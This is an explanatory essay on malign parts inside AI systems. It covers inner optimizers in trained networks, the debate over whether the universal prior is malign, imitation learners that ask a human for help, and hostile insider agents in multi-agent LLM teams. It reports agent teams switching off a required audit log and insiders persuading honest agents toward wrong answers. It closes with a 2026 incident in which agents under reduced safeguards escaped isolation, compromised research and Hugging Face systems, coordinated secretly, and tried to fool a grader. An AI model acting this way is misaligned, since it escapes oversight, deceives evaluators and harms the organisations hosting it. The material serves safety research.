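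Another approach is to train many networks and act only when they agree. If at least one of 100 networks is benign and always as accurate as the others, the malign ones can't make the system act on an output that it rejects. If each network had an independent 10% chance of being benign and accurate, the hospital would need 44 of them to be 99% sure of having one. Demski thinks the chances are probably almost entirely correlated, so even a much larger group might not contain one. He considers it a more serious problem that a malign network can still block agreement. It could disagree on the one night when a ward urgently needs an antibiotic, and the hospital's order would then have to wait for human advice.

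### Search inside trained networks

Researchers have found some of this planning machinery by looking inside networks. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Jenner and colleagues trained simple linear readouts on the internal activity of Leela Chess Zero, a chess-playing network, and detected the best moves up to three ply ahead, where a ply is one player's move. But a network can contain a look-ahead search that does not control its moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in which learned priors, expectations absorbed in training, override the search.

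*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more detailed account of a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without being given a planning procedure. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. The researchers found that 59 of these channels hold the plan. For example, a high number on a square in one channel means a box on that square will move right.

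The network builds its plans from both ends, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, negative values travel back along it and erase its last steps, so another path can emerge. If two paths remain, they suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

To check that these channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what they carried over from one step to the next. Erasing the 59 plan channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers, they also erased a random 37 of the plan channels, which cut the share by 41.3%. In a test on 10,000 moves, rewriting the channels that represent box movements changed the network's action 86.3% of the time. After they made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, the network also solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had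 trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

The researchers conclude that inner optimizers that act as agents exist, and that this network's goal differs slightly from the one it was trained on. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the values in the plan channels don't reflect the length of a path. The network usually takes short paths because they connect to the target sooner. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. They describe the difference between the goals as benign.

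It is somewhat debatable whether the network meets the definition from Hubinger and colleagues. It clearly constructs and compares plans, but the definition also requires an explicitly represented objective. The values that spread from the targets work somewhat like one, but the preference for short paths comes only from how fast paths grow. As for whether the optimizer is a part or the whole, the plan occupies most of the network's channels, and the study describes one planning process rather than two with different aims. The main analysis covers one trained network, though the central findings also held in four others.

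The evidence from language models is weaker. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* cites a study in which a simple readout could predict words four tokens (words or parts of words) ahead in GPT-2, a 2019 model, but only from some of its layers. Such a readout shows that information about later words is present, but not that the model uses it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore distinguishes representations that could support planning from sites that causally drive it, which researchers find by replacing internal activity and checking whether the later text changes. Models with strong representations of future words did not always have such a site, and whether one formed depended on the model's size and architecture. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

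None of these studies found a separate optimizer with a conflicting goal that arose without anyone training for it. Researchers have deliberately trained models to have hidden objectives, but those models aren't evidence of how often such objectives arise on their own. Sokoban was unlikely to reveal a conflicting goal because the game offers little to pursue besides getting boxes onto targets. Planning in a language model is weak evidence of a goal, since a model can prepare the end of a line of verse without aiming for anything beyond that line.

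## Malign hypotheses in predictors: an enemy inside or a mistaken belief?

A forecaster can contain a hostile agent even if it has no goal and nobody trained it to search for anything. It only has to weigh many explanations of its data, because some explanations describe whole worlds, and those worlds can contain agents. The hospital's strange forecaster, with its manipulative hypothesis, was an example.

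Researchers have mostly studied malign hypotheses in an idealized predictor with unlimited computing power. They disagree about how much weight the predictor would give to the agent in such a hypothesis, and about whether that agent would be an attacker or just something the predictor had good reason to believe in.

### Prediction with the universal prior

The universal prior, which many researchers call the Solomonoff prior after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the data. A program that is $\ell$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so every extra bit halves the weight. The total weight of a string of digits $x$ is

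$$M(x) = \sum_{p \to x} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum covers every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$. Somebody who has seen 0101 and wants to predict the next digit compares $M(01010)$ with $M(01011)$. If the second is three times as large, the forecast is a 75% chance of a 1.

Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a short program that takes a trillion years gets more weight than a slightly longer one that finishes in a second. No computer can calculate $M$ exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever print another digit.

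The shortest program for a task may work in a roundabout way. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) imagines a programming language in which people must type each character of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is to write it in ordinary Python, put it in quotation marks, and have the language run the quoted code. If the new language has a security feature that Python lacks, the shortest programs all bypass it.

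Xu then considers programs that predict what a person will type. One simulates the person and the room, another simulates the Earth, and a third simulates the universe from its beginning. A fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and copies the answer from them. The fourth program wastes a huge amount of computation, but the universal prior doesn't penalize that, and the program could be the shortest if the other universe has simpler laws.

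### Agents who want to influence a forecast

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that the universal prior may be malign because of programs like the fourth one. Very simple rules can produce rich worlds. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours. He guesses that about 16 bytes could specify the game, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a rule for reading digits off one cell, though he would accept anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes.

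Agents in such a world might discover that its laws are simple. They could infer that their world is one of the short programs in the universal prior, and that they can affect other people's forecasts by controlling the place where the program reads its output. Xu illustrates this with a program that simulates our universe and, from 2100 on, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. People could control that program's output by moving iron. The program is too complicated to have much weight in the prior, but agents could look for the simplest places a program might read from.

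They would do this to gain influence in other universes. Somebody there might use the prior to decide which AI to build, and the agents could supply a design that serves their own values. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives another example, in which people ask a predictor what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, so that they can use the conclusions right away. To corrupt such forecasts, the agents would first have to simulate the people who rely on them and predict those people's data correctly. They would make their false forecast only when an important decision depended on it. Philosophers call this kind of influence acausal because no signal passes between the two worlds, and the agents affect the predictor only because it computes what they would do.

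The objection that hostile programs must be longer, which Demski answered for inner optimizers, comes up here too. Xu replies that the program only has to specify a world, and the agents in it come up with the hostile strategy themselves. A program for our universe likewise wouldn't need an extra line for the invention of chess.

Agents with different aims might also push forecasts in opposite directions and cancel one another out, but Xu thinks a single simple world might dominate any particular version of the prior. Even if 100 worlds had equal weight, each could try to influence the forecast with a probability of 1%, so they would rarely conflict.

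### A difference of five bits

Suppose the hospital's forecaster has only two hypotheses left. The honest one models the hospital and takes 20 bits to write down. The manipulative one models a world of agents who simulate the hospital, and it takes 25. (Real hypotheses would be vastly longer, but only the difference between their lengths affects the result.) The honest hypothesis has $2^5$, or 32, times the weight of the other, so the manipulative one has a share of

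$$\frac{1}{1+32} \approx 3\%.$$

After each night, the forecaster multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened. As long as the two hypotheses make identical forecasts, both weights change by the same factor, so the share stays at 3% even after ten years of perfect forecasts.

On the day the agents have chosen, an infection is spreading. The honest hypothesis predicts that the wards will need an unusual antibiotic, while the manipulative hypothesis predicts that they won't. The forecaster gives a 97% chance that they will, and the hospital stocks up. By the next morning, the manipulative hypothesis has zero weight because the data have refuted it.

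If the manipulative hypothesis is 15 bits long and the honest one is 20, the manipulative one has 97% of the weight on all those quiet nights. On the chosen day, the forecaster gives a 97% chance that nobody will need the antibiotic, so the hospital doesn't order it. The forecaster drops the manipulative hypothesis the next morning, but by then the ward has run out of the antibiotic.

The usual guarantee for this kind of predictor doesn't rule this out because, like a guarantee of low regret, it doesn't limit when the errors come. Because every hypothesis $h$ is one of the terms in the sum, $M$ always gives the data at least $2^{-\ell(h)}$ times the probability that $h$ gives them. Taking logarithms and adding up over all nights $t$ gives

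$$\sum_t \log_2 \frac{h(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{M(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \le \ell(h),$$

where $x_t$ is what happened on night $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Over its whole life, then, the forecaster can lose at most 20 bits compared with the honest hypothesis. But on the chosen day it gave the truth a chance of 1 in 33, which costs only about 5 bits. The bound leaves room for three such days, or for a single day on which the forecaster gives the truth a chance of one in a million.

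An error about bandages counts as much toward the bound as an error about the only drug that would help a ward full of patients, so the agents can save their one large error for the night when the stakes are highest.

Two commenters argued about this under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a 2025 post by Cole Wyeth. One favoured a computable version of the predictor, with limits on the length and running time of its programs, and trusted it because a similar error bound still holds. The other replied that a hypothesis with goals can stay well within the bound and choose when to be wrong. Such a hypothesis could also make false forecasts about options that nobody is likely to choose. For example, the hospital might ask what would happen if it changed supplier. If the predicted outcome is bad enough, the hospital keeps its current supplier, so nobody discovers the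 forecast was false and the hypothesis loses no weight.

### Which program is shorter

Whether 3% or 97% is more realistic depends on the lengths of programs that nobody has written. An honest program would be long, because it has to specify the laws of nature and where in the universe the hospital's stock records are. Picking out one planet among a trillion takes about 40 bits, and the program would still have to locate the hospital on that planet. Christiano thought a manipulative program could therefore be shorter.

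Wyeth calls the predictor's universe Predictoria and the agents' universe Adversaria. At first he dismissed Christiano's argument because a program for Adversaria also has to find the right records, inside the agents' simulations. He later noticed that such a program has an advantage, because the agents would simulate only places where somebody makes decisions. A program for Predictoria has to distinguish the hospital from the inside of every star and every cloud of dust.

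Xu estimates that this advantage saves roughly 30 to 40 bits, far more than the 5 bits that separated the two hypotheses in the hospital. He gets this figure by supposing that the agents consider only the one universe in a million, or in a billion, whose version of the prior favours them, and that only one decision in 1,000 is important enough to interest them.

Cohen and Hutter reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a program without agents can make the same saving. Such a program defines what counts as an important and exploitable decision and then picks one. A manipulative program has to describe a world whose agents do this picking and are willing to devote resources to a scheme whose success they can never check. Cohen and Hutter expect the program without agents to be shorter, and it contains nobody with a reason to mislead the hospital.

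This reply is persuasive unless the idea of an important decision takes fewer bits to specify through the agents' world than to define directly. Wyeth thinks the idea of intelligence, at least, might take few bits to specify that way, because intelligent life pervades Adversaria. The dispute is about the difference in length between two very long programs, and a few bits either way would change the answer.

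### A belief or an attack

Wyeth used to think that even if the manipulative program really were shorter, this would not amount to an attack. In his view, the universal prior was a proper way to weigh the evidence, so if it assigned significant probability to the simulators, people should too.

Wyeth quotes an argument by Dai for why this might be reasonable. Dai imagines that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria, each with hidden machinery for changing crucial events. People in Predictoria can't tell whether they are in the original or a copy, so they should expect the laws of physics to fail at some point. A forecaster that predicts the same thing isn't gullible. If 97% is the right degree of belief, a hospital that runs out of the antibiotic is one of the unlucky 3%, and a pharmacist with the same information would have made the same forecast.

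Wyeth partly gave up this defence after several researchers, especially Sam Eisenstat, convinced him that the universal prior involves a mistake that people don't make. People know that anything making predictions about the world is running somewhere in that world, so they aren't surprised that their data come from a sensor on an inhabited planet and not from a cloud of dust. The universal prior leaves this fact out, so under it the sensor's location is a coincidence that takes many bits to describe. A world of agents who simulate only decision-makers could explain that coincidence.

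Wyeth compares this to an argument for the existence of God. In that argument, it seems unlikely that you would be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking being who takes an interest in you made the universe, and you should find out what He wants. Wyeth thinks that people are right to resist this reasoning, but that the universal prior would give it more weight than they do.

If so, the forecaster has a mistaken belief and the agents exploit it. A mistaken belief doesn't rule out an enemy, since the victim of a confidence trick has one too. The hypothesis is hostile, not merely faulty, because its errors adapt. If the hospital moves its decision about antibiotics from Tuesday to Friday, agents who foresee the change will move their false forecast too. The forecaster itself runs the program in which the agents choose the day, so it contains a process that selects outputs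 for a conflicting goal, even though it holds this process only as a belief.

We can't expect the forecaster to notice the difference. A commenter under Wyeth's post suggested that an agent with a good decision theory could refuse to do what the simulators want, which would leave them no reason to try. Another replied that every decision theory needs a picture of the situation, and that an agent gets this picture from its prior. From the inside, malign agents are "just beliefs about the way the world is". The agent might see only that its model now predicts disaster after nearly every available action, with no sign of a simulator. If it concluded that its beliefs were hostile, that conclusion would also come from its prior.

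Wyeth still has many doubts about the argument. Adversaria needs simple laws, and intelligent life has to evolve there without help from the program, because a program that described intelligence directly could use the description to find the hospital's records. Demski pointed out that life should also evolve fairly early, since it may take many bits to point to a very late time. The inhabitants need enormous computing power and a strong wish to influence universes they can never visit. They may also have to coordinate with other civilizations trying to do the same. Predictoria has to be computable, preferably simple, and able to reason about Adversaria.

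Manipulative hypotheses also lose weight when the interference they predict doesn't happen. Suppose they have 97% of the weight, divided equally among ten dates on which the agents might interfere. After five dates have passed without incident, the remaining manipulative hypotheses have 94%. After nine they have 76%, and after the tenth they have none. But this protection comes slowly, and the share of the weight supporting a false forecast rises from about 10% on the first date to 76% on the tenth. Dai thinks the agents could avoid losing any weight by stopping each simulation after they interfere and starting a new one from an untouched copy. Wyeth expects the predictor to learn eventually that nobody is interfering, though perhaps only after many years. Overall, he guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

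### Agents who cannot compute the prior

nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, raises a different objection. The agents live inside a computer program, so they can do only what a program can do. They can't calculate the universal prior and they can't simulate anybody who uses it, which makes it hard to see how they could work out what they want it to predict.

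The agents could instead study the computable methods that civilizations use in place of the universal prior. But a practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe with all its galaxies is extremely slow. According to nostalgebraist, the agents therefore can't influence practical methods, even though they can reason about them. They can influence the universal prior, but they can't reason about it well enough to use that influence. They also have a problem if they simulate someone who uses their own world's output. The simulation has to contain the agents' world, which contains the simulation, so it always runs behind. By the time the agents see somebody read their output, that moment is in their own past.

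A commenter replied that the agents only need a more efficient method of prediction than the predictor's, and don't need to reproduce the predictor itself. Suppose a government asks ten experts for advice. One of them can guess how the government will decide whom to trust, and what the other nine are bad at, without recreating the government and the other experts to test those guesses.

nostalgebraist wasn't satisfied, because a small approximation can sometimes change the whole result. The layer of air next to an aeroplane's wing is very thin, but engineers who leave it out of their calculations will be badly wrong about the forces on the wing. The agents' estimate of the prior might contain an even rougher estimate of the same prior, and so on, and nobody knows where this series leads. The commenter answered that chess programs face a similar series, since each player has to think about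 what the other is thinking. They can play well even if they assume that the moves far ahead are random.

The commenter's reply makes the agents' task seem possible. But the commenter accepted that a predictor that makes the best possible use of its computing power shouldn't have this problem, because no hypothesis inside it could predict more efficiently. Real predictors are unlikely to use their computing power that well.

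People also dispute whether any of this applies to real predictors. Xu suggests that the argument might not matter in practice because the prior is so difficult to compute, but he notes that Christiano made roughly the same argument about neural networks. A reviewer commenting on Xu's post attributes the danger to a combination of three conditions: the predictor prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations, and it can reason well enough to estimate which civilizations would simulate it. Any powerful predictor would need the first, so the reviewer would change the second. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, likewise thinks that the argument doesn't depend on the Solomonoff prior. In the discussion of nostalgebraist's post, however, another commenter expected an AI that grew out of a language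 model to dismiss hypotheses about malign simulators, as people do. Both sides rely on arguments and rough estimates rather than on the discovery of such a hypothesis in a working predictor.

### An imitator that asks for help

The forecaster can detect when its hypotheses disagree, even if it can't identify which one is malign. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use this to design a learner that imitates a person and asks that person for help when its hypotheses disagree. In the hospital, the learner would imitate the pharmacist, and each hypothesis would be a model of how she chooses orders.

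The learner ranks its models by weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each possible action $a$, it then finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models $\pi$ gives to that action, and it acts with these lowest probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and it uses the remainder to ask for help:

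$$\theta = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi\ \text{kept}} \pi(a).$$

For example, suppose one model gives a 90% chance that the pharmacist would order the antibiotic and another gives 60%. The learner then has a 60% chance of ordering it, a 10% chance of leaving it out, and the remaining 30% chance of asking her.

On the day the agents have chosen, the honest model assigns probability 1 to the pharmacist ordering the antibiotic, and the manipulative model assigns it probability 0. The lowest probability that either model gives is therefore zero for both ordering and not ordering, so the learner always asks her. Even if the manipulative model has 97% of the weight, the learner still keeps the honest model, and so still asks, as long as $\alpha$ is no more than about 3%. The pharmacist orders the antibiotic, which refutes the manipulative model.

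A malign model can therefore force the learner to consult the pharmacist, but it can't make the learner do something that the honest model rules out. Blocking agreement also achieves less here than in a group of networks that can act only when they all agree, because the pharmacist then makes the decision. If she does what the malign model ruled out, the learner discards that model. She has to be available whenever the learner consults her.

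Cohen and colleagues prove that this works under certain assumptions. Let $w$ be the starting weight of the true model of the pharmacist. The probability that the learner always keeps this model is at least $1 - \alpha/w$. The chance of asking also shrinks over time, because

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\Big] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the chance of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. The sum of the cubes is finite, so questions become rarer and rarer, though they may never stop completely. Another theorem covers whole sequences of events. If a disaster would be extremely unlikely with the pharmacist in charge, there is a limit on how likely it can be with the learner in charge. That limit falls much more slowly than the pharmacist's own risk does.

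The guarantee can allow far more questions than any pharmacist could answer. If the true model takes 20 bits, $w$ is about one in a million. To be 99.9% sure of always keeping that model, the hospital needs an $\alpha$ of about one in a billion. With only two possible actions, the right-hand side is then about $5 \times 10^{34}$. If $\alpha$ shrinks in proportion to $w$, every extra bit in the true model multiplies this number by about 16. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether anyone can prove a better bound.

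In the paper's small test, the learner did much better than the theorem requires. It imitated a travel agency employee who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The learner had 531,441 models to consider, and a client would quit once the evidence was 100 to 1 that the choices didn't follow the client's tastes. Over 32,768 steps, a client needed a restaurant about 12,300 times. In 20 runs, the learner asked for help an average of about 487 times, or roughly 4% of the times a client needed a restaurant, and no client quit. If every model starts with equal weight, the theorem's limit for the same test is more than $10^{50}$.

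The proofs assume that the true model is on the learner's list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The programmers also have to estimate that model's weight to choose $\alpha$. The theorem about disasters further assumes that an order has the same effects whether the learner or the pharmacist places it.

The first assumption is especially important if there are malign hypotheses. Suppose the best honest model is only approximate and gives the pharmacist's actual choice a 95% chance each time, while a manipulative model gives it 100%. If the two start with equal weight and $\alpha$ is one in a billion, the learner drops the honest model after the pharmacist has placed about 400 orders herself. If only the manipulative model is left by the chosen day, the learner doesn't ask.

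Imitating people limits a system to roughly human performance, and two papers propose ways to exceed that limit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests predicting what people would do under conditions that have never occurred, which could produce work beyond anything in the training data. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that pursues a goal cautiously, asks a mentor for help less and less often, and eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor. Apart from a toy case, the paper gives only informal reasons to expect the agent to do much better than the mentor.

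### Whether imitation is safe without asking

Cohen and Hutter later argued that even an advanced imitator that doesn't ask for help would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. An imitator that did both would be imitating humans terribly, which training discourages.

This argument gives a strong reason to doubt that an imitator would seize power as a matter of course. It is weaker against a hypothesis that imitates people perfectly for ten years and then makes one deliberate error, because that hypothesis passes nearly every test of imitation. Cohen and Hutter's case against such a hypothesis depends on their claim that a program without agents would be shorter.

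Cohen and Hutter also answer several arguments that a predictor could develop dangerous aims of its own. One is that people plan, so a predictor of human behaviour must be able to plan too. They reply that a plan does nothing until something carries it out. To predict how the pharmacist will bargain with a supplier, the forecaster might work out which emails she would send, but working them out doesn't send them.

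Another argument is that a predictor may need a goal-directed process to decide which calculations are worth running, and that this process might try to take over more computers. Cohen and Hutter answer that the process only observes its choices affecting the calculation it is part of. It can do its job with a simple model of that calculation, so it doesn't need a more complicated model in which its choices affect the outside world.

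These replies don't apply as well to the agents in a manipulative hypothesis. The argument for a malign prior assumes that those agents have already worked out that somebody outside is using their forecasts. They also don't need anything to carry out a plan for them, because they want the hospital to act on the forecast itself.

### A predictor without aims

The idealized forecaster runs programs and adds up their weights, without trying to help or harm anybody. If being malign requires trying to achieve something bad, the forecaster as a whole isn't malign, whether the manipulative hypothesis has 3% of the weight or 97%. A strict ban on hostile parts would rule out both cases, because the universal prior includes every program, including hostile ones. The hypothesis's share of the weight does distinguish the cases, because it largely determines whether the hospital buys the antibiotic on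 the chosen day.

The harm also depends on what people connect the forecaster to. A planner whose goal is to serve the pharmacist will still leave out the antibiotic if it trusts the false forecast, much as Kosoy's well-meaning Alpha served Beta. A forecast that nobody acts on does no damage and gives the agents nothing to gain. Xu notes that if every civilization refused to make decisions with the universal prior, nobody would have a reason to manipulate it. He also suggests using precise historical data to determine which version of the prior to use, which would make the choice hard for agents elsewhere to predict.

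A hospital that wants to keep its forecaster could let it handle routine orders alone and have the pharmacist review the large ones. When she reviews an order, she should see the forecasts of hypotheses with little weight as well as the average, because in the 97% case the warning about the antibiotic came from the hypotheses with the other 3% of the weight.

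## Hostile agents in teams of AI agents

People can list every member of a team of AI agents, which nobody can do for the agents that a forecaster's hypotheses describe. They can also read the members' messages and rerun a job with one member replaced. Researchers have used this to measure how much one hostile member can influence a group, and to test whether a team of well-behaved agents behaves well as a whole.

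### How a team divides its work

A scaffold determines which part of a job each agent does, whose messages it reads and how the agents' answers are combined. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for teams of language-model agents, covers three common arrangements. In the first, a central orchestrator agent plans the job, assigns each step and tracks progress. In a sequential team, the agents take turns in a fixed order and no agent oversees the whole job. In a collaborative team, each agent decides which agent to hand the work to next.

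The harm the hospital's tenth agent can do depends on its place in the team. As the orchestrator, it could decide which stock levels the other agents check. As the last agent in a sequence, it could change the order after the others had finished. If it only tracks deliveries, it can do neither, but it can still skew the delivery times that the others rely on.

An agent also gains influence when others revise their answers after reading its answer. Suppose three honest agents think a ward needs 100 vials and a hostile one insists on 60. In each round, the honest agents change their estimates to the average of all four. They reach 90 after one round, about 77 after three and about 62 after ten. The hostile agent is only a quarter of the team, but it draws the others toward 60 because it never changes its estimate. If the hospital had taken the median of the first four estimates, it would have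 ordered 100 vials.

### One hostile member among honest ones

TAMAS has five teams of four agents, one each for news, education, finance, health care and law. It contains 100 harmless tasks and 300 attacks, 50 of each of six types. In one type, the researchers add hostile instructions to only one agent's prompt, and that agent then gives false or inconsistent answers or misuses its tools. In other types, several agents collude or contradict one another, or the attack arrives through the user's request or through material the agents read. Kavathekar and colleagues tested the teams with ten language models and concluded that such teams are highly vulnerable. They expected an agent that talks nonsense to be easier to detect than one that persuades.

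Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, measured the effect of a subtler hostile member in a simple game. Three honest agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, start at random whole numbers from 0 to 20 and try to reach the same number within ten rounds. In each round, every agent sends a short message and picks its next number. A fourth member, the insider, tries to stop the honest agents from agreeing. One version of the insider had only a hidden instruction to do this, while another was trained against a model of how the honest agents react. For comparison, the researchers also ran the game with a fourth honest agent instead of the insider.

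Over 500 runs of each condition, the honest agents met 95% of the time without an insider, 86% with the instructed one and 83% with the trained one. The difference between the two insiders is 13 runs, which chance could easily produce. The result also varied with the honest agents' assigned temperaments. When two were stubborn and one was suggestible, the trained insider cut agreement from 96% to 70%. When two were stubborn and one was neutral, agreement rose from 82% to 96%, though 50 runs of each combination are too few to support a firm conclusion.

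Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, found a much larger effect. They repeated the game with a different model, Qwen3.5-9B, and an insider that had learned to write its own persuasive messages. They also held debates over multiple-choice exam questions. Three honest agents and an insider first answered alone, then read one another's arguments and reconsidered. The insider always argued for a wrong answer that the researchers had picked in advance. The team's answer was the majority view of the three honest agents, so the insider had no vote.

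| Study | Honest members | Measure of success | Without insider | With insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 3 × GPT-4o | Agreement in ten rounds | 95% | 83–86% |
| Ju and colleagues | 3 × Qwen3.5-9B | Agreement in ten rounds | 46% | 14% |
| Ju and colleagues | 3 × Qwen3.5-9B | Correct answer in debate | 69% | 25% |

In the earlier voting calculation, a hostile member that could only vote changed about 2% of the results. The debate insider, which could only talk, lowered the share of correct answers by 44 percentage points. Outvoting a hostile member therefore offers little protection if the honest members listen to it before they vote.

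The insider also did not need to be more capable than the other agents. In the consensus game, it ran on a model less than half the size of theirs. A language model that monitored the debates flagged the insider in only 13% of them, compared with 59% for the strongest earlier attack, which left accuracy at 43%.

The insider also had the honest agents' instructions and records of their past conversations, and it had been trained specifically to persuade them. An agent that turns hostile by accident might have none of these advantages.

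Training the honest agents also limited the insider's effect. Ju and colleagues ran their insider against these agents, then trained the agents to prefer the answers they had given when nobody was attacking them. This largely removed the effect of both the insider and the strongest earlier attack. Existing defences against unreliable members had left the insider effective. An attacker could train a new insider against the retrained agents, so developers might have to repeat the defence.

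Researchers had instructed or trained all these members to be hostile. The experiments measure how much influence a hostile member has, but do not estimate how often one would arise.

### Well-behaved members in a badly behaved team

A team can also go wrong without any hostile member. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents that all ran on the same model. In ten tasks, a consultancy had to write a business proposal. The researchers based these on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, so an obvious way to profit was something a regulator had called unlawful. In the other two tasks, a software team had to write a program. One program recommended news articles and could get more views by recommending misinformation. The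 other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis and could save money by missing some cases.

The teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. "Ethics" means following the published guidelines that Anthropic, where most of the researchers work, trains its Claude models to follow. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of the gap was due to single agents refusing more tasks, since a refusal counts as perfectly ethical. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters also found a gap when they scored 74 proposals without knowing who had written them.

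The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents working on a narrow part of the task lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole job, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. When some agents refused, the others stopped emailing them and sent work to more willing agents. The agent that assembled the final proposal then had little reason to refuse. Adding reviews alone did not eliminate the problem.

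Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, and they don't claim that every model shows the gap. Their result is still a problem for anyone who wants to certify a team by inspecting its members. Christiano hoped to find properties, such as "not evil", that are preserved when people combine agents into larger systems. Here, following the developer's guidelines was not preserved, although the researchers used ordinary combinations of roles and messages. A strict ban on hostile parts wouldn't have caught the problem either, because no member had a hostile goal.

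Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, studied how individually harmless messages can add up to a violation. He wanted to know which messages a bad decision depends on. Let $h(S)$ be how strongly a model favours a forbidden action after reading the set of messages $S$, measured as log-odds. If $M$ is the full set, then message $i$ has

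$$\text{necessity } \delta_i = h(M) - h(M \setminus \{i\}), \qquad \text{sufficiency } s_i = h(\{i\}) - h(\varnothing).$$

A message's necessity is how much support an action loses when the message is deleted, and its sufficiency is how much support the message provides alone. Suppose two of the hospital's agents each report that the order log is no longer needed, and a third then switches the log off. Each report is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because deleting one leaves the other.

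Chidichimo constructed conversations containing messages that supported a forbidden action, and kept 1,670 in which those messages pushed the model towards it. The model broke the rule 93% of the time. Deleting the message with the highest necessity lowered the rate to 45%. Deleting a group of messages selected by his method lowered it to 6%, but deleting the same number of random messages left it at 88%. The difference between deleting one message and deleting the selected group was greatest where three messages were interchangeable. In those conversations, deleting one of the three left the rate at 99%, and deleting the selected group lowered it to 10%.

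He also let agents write their own messages. In one task, the agents deployed software under a rule that the audit log must stay on. They switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions, including 40% of those in which they had an incentive and 13% of those under neutral conditions. Of the 485 logging violations he could analyse, 61% rested on redundant messages. In another task, which involved approving requests, none of 1,800 decisions broke the rule, so the same kind of team can be safe in one job and unsafe in another.

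Hostile agents can also use redundancy by repeating a false claim. In a meeting-scheduling experiment, adversarial agents kept claiming that a participant was away all week. Chidichimo took 220 cases in which another agent had believed this claim and questioned that agent again. It repeated the falsehood 58% of the time when it saw the full conversation, 50% after he deleted the single most necessary message, and 2% after he deleted the selected group of messages.

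This shows a weakness in measuring a part's control by replacing one part at a time. If three of the hospital's agents send the same slanted report, replacing any one of them may change nothing, so each will appear to have almost no control. The pharmacist would have to replace all three together to see that they determine the order. A team of ten has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three to try.

Deletion can also do damage. In recorded games of Among Us, in which players try to vote out hidden impostors, deleting the selected material reduced how often a correct vote was repeated from 92% to 54%. The method identifies what a decision depends on, but somebody still has to judge whether the decision was bad.

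### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents formed without anyone planning it, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models running under reduced safeguards broke out of their isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

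METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' conduct. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, far more than three people could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to help. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR warns that they made errors and may have described the attacking agents too charitably.

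The agents were working on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a secret code, or "flag", as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into this way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but they all installed software from the same internal store. Some of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, discovered they could leave messages for one another there.

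On the evening of 8 July, one agent used the store to ask for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting. About 1,200 eventually took part, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents that METR linked to the attack ran on an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this check. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

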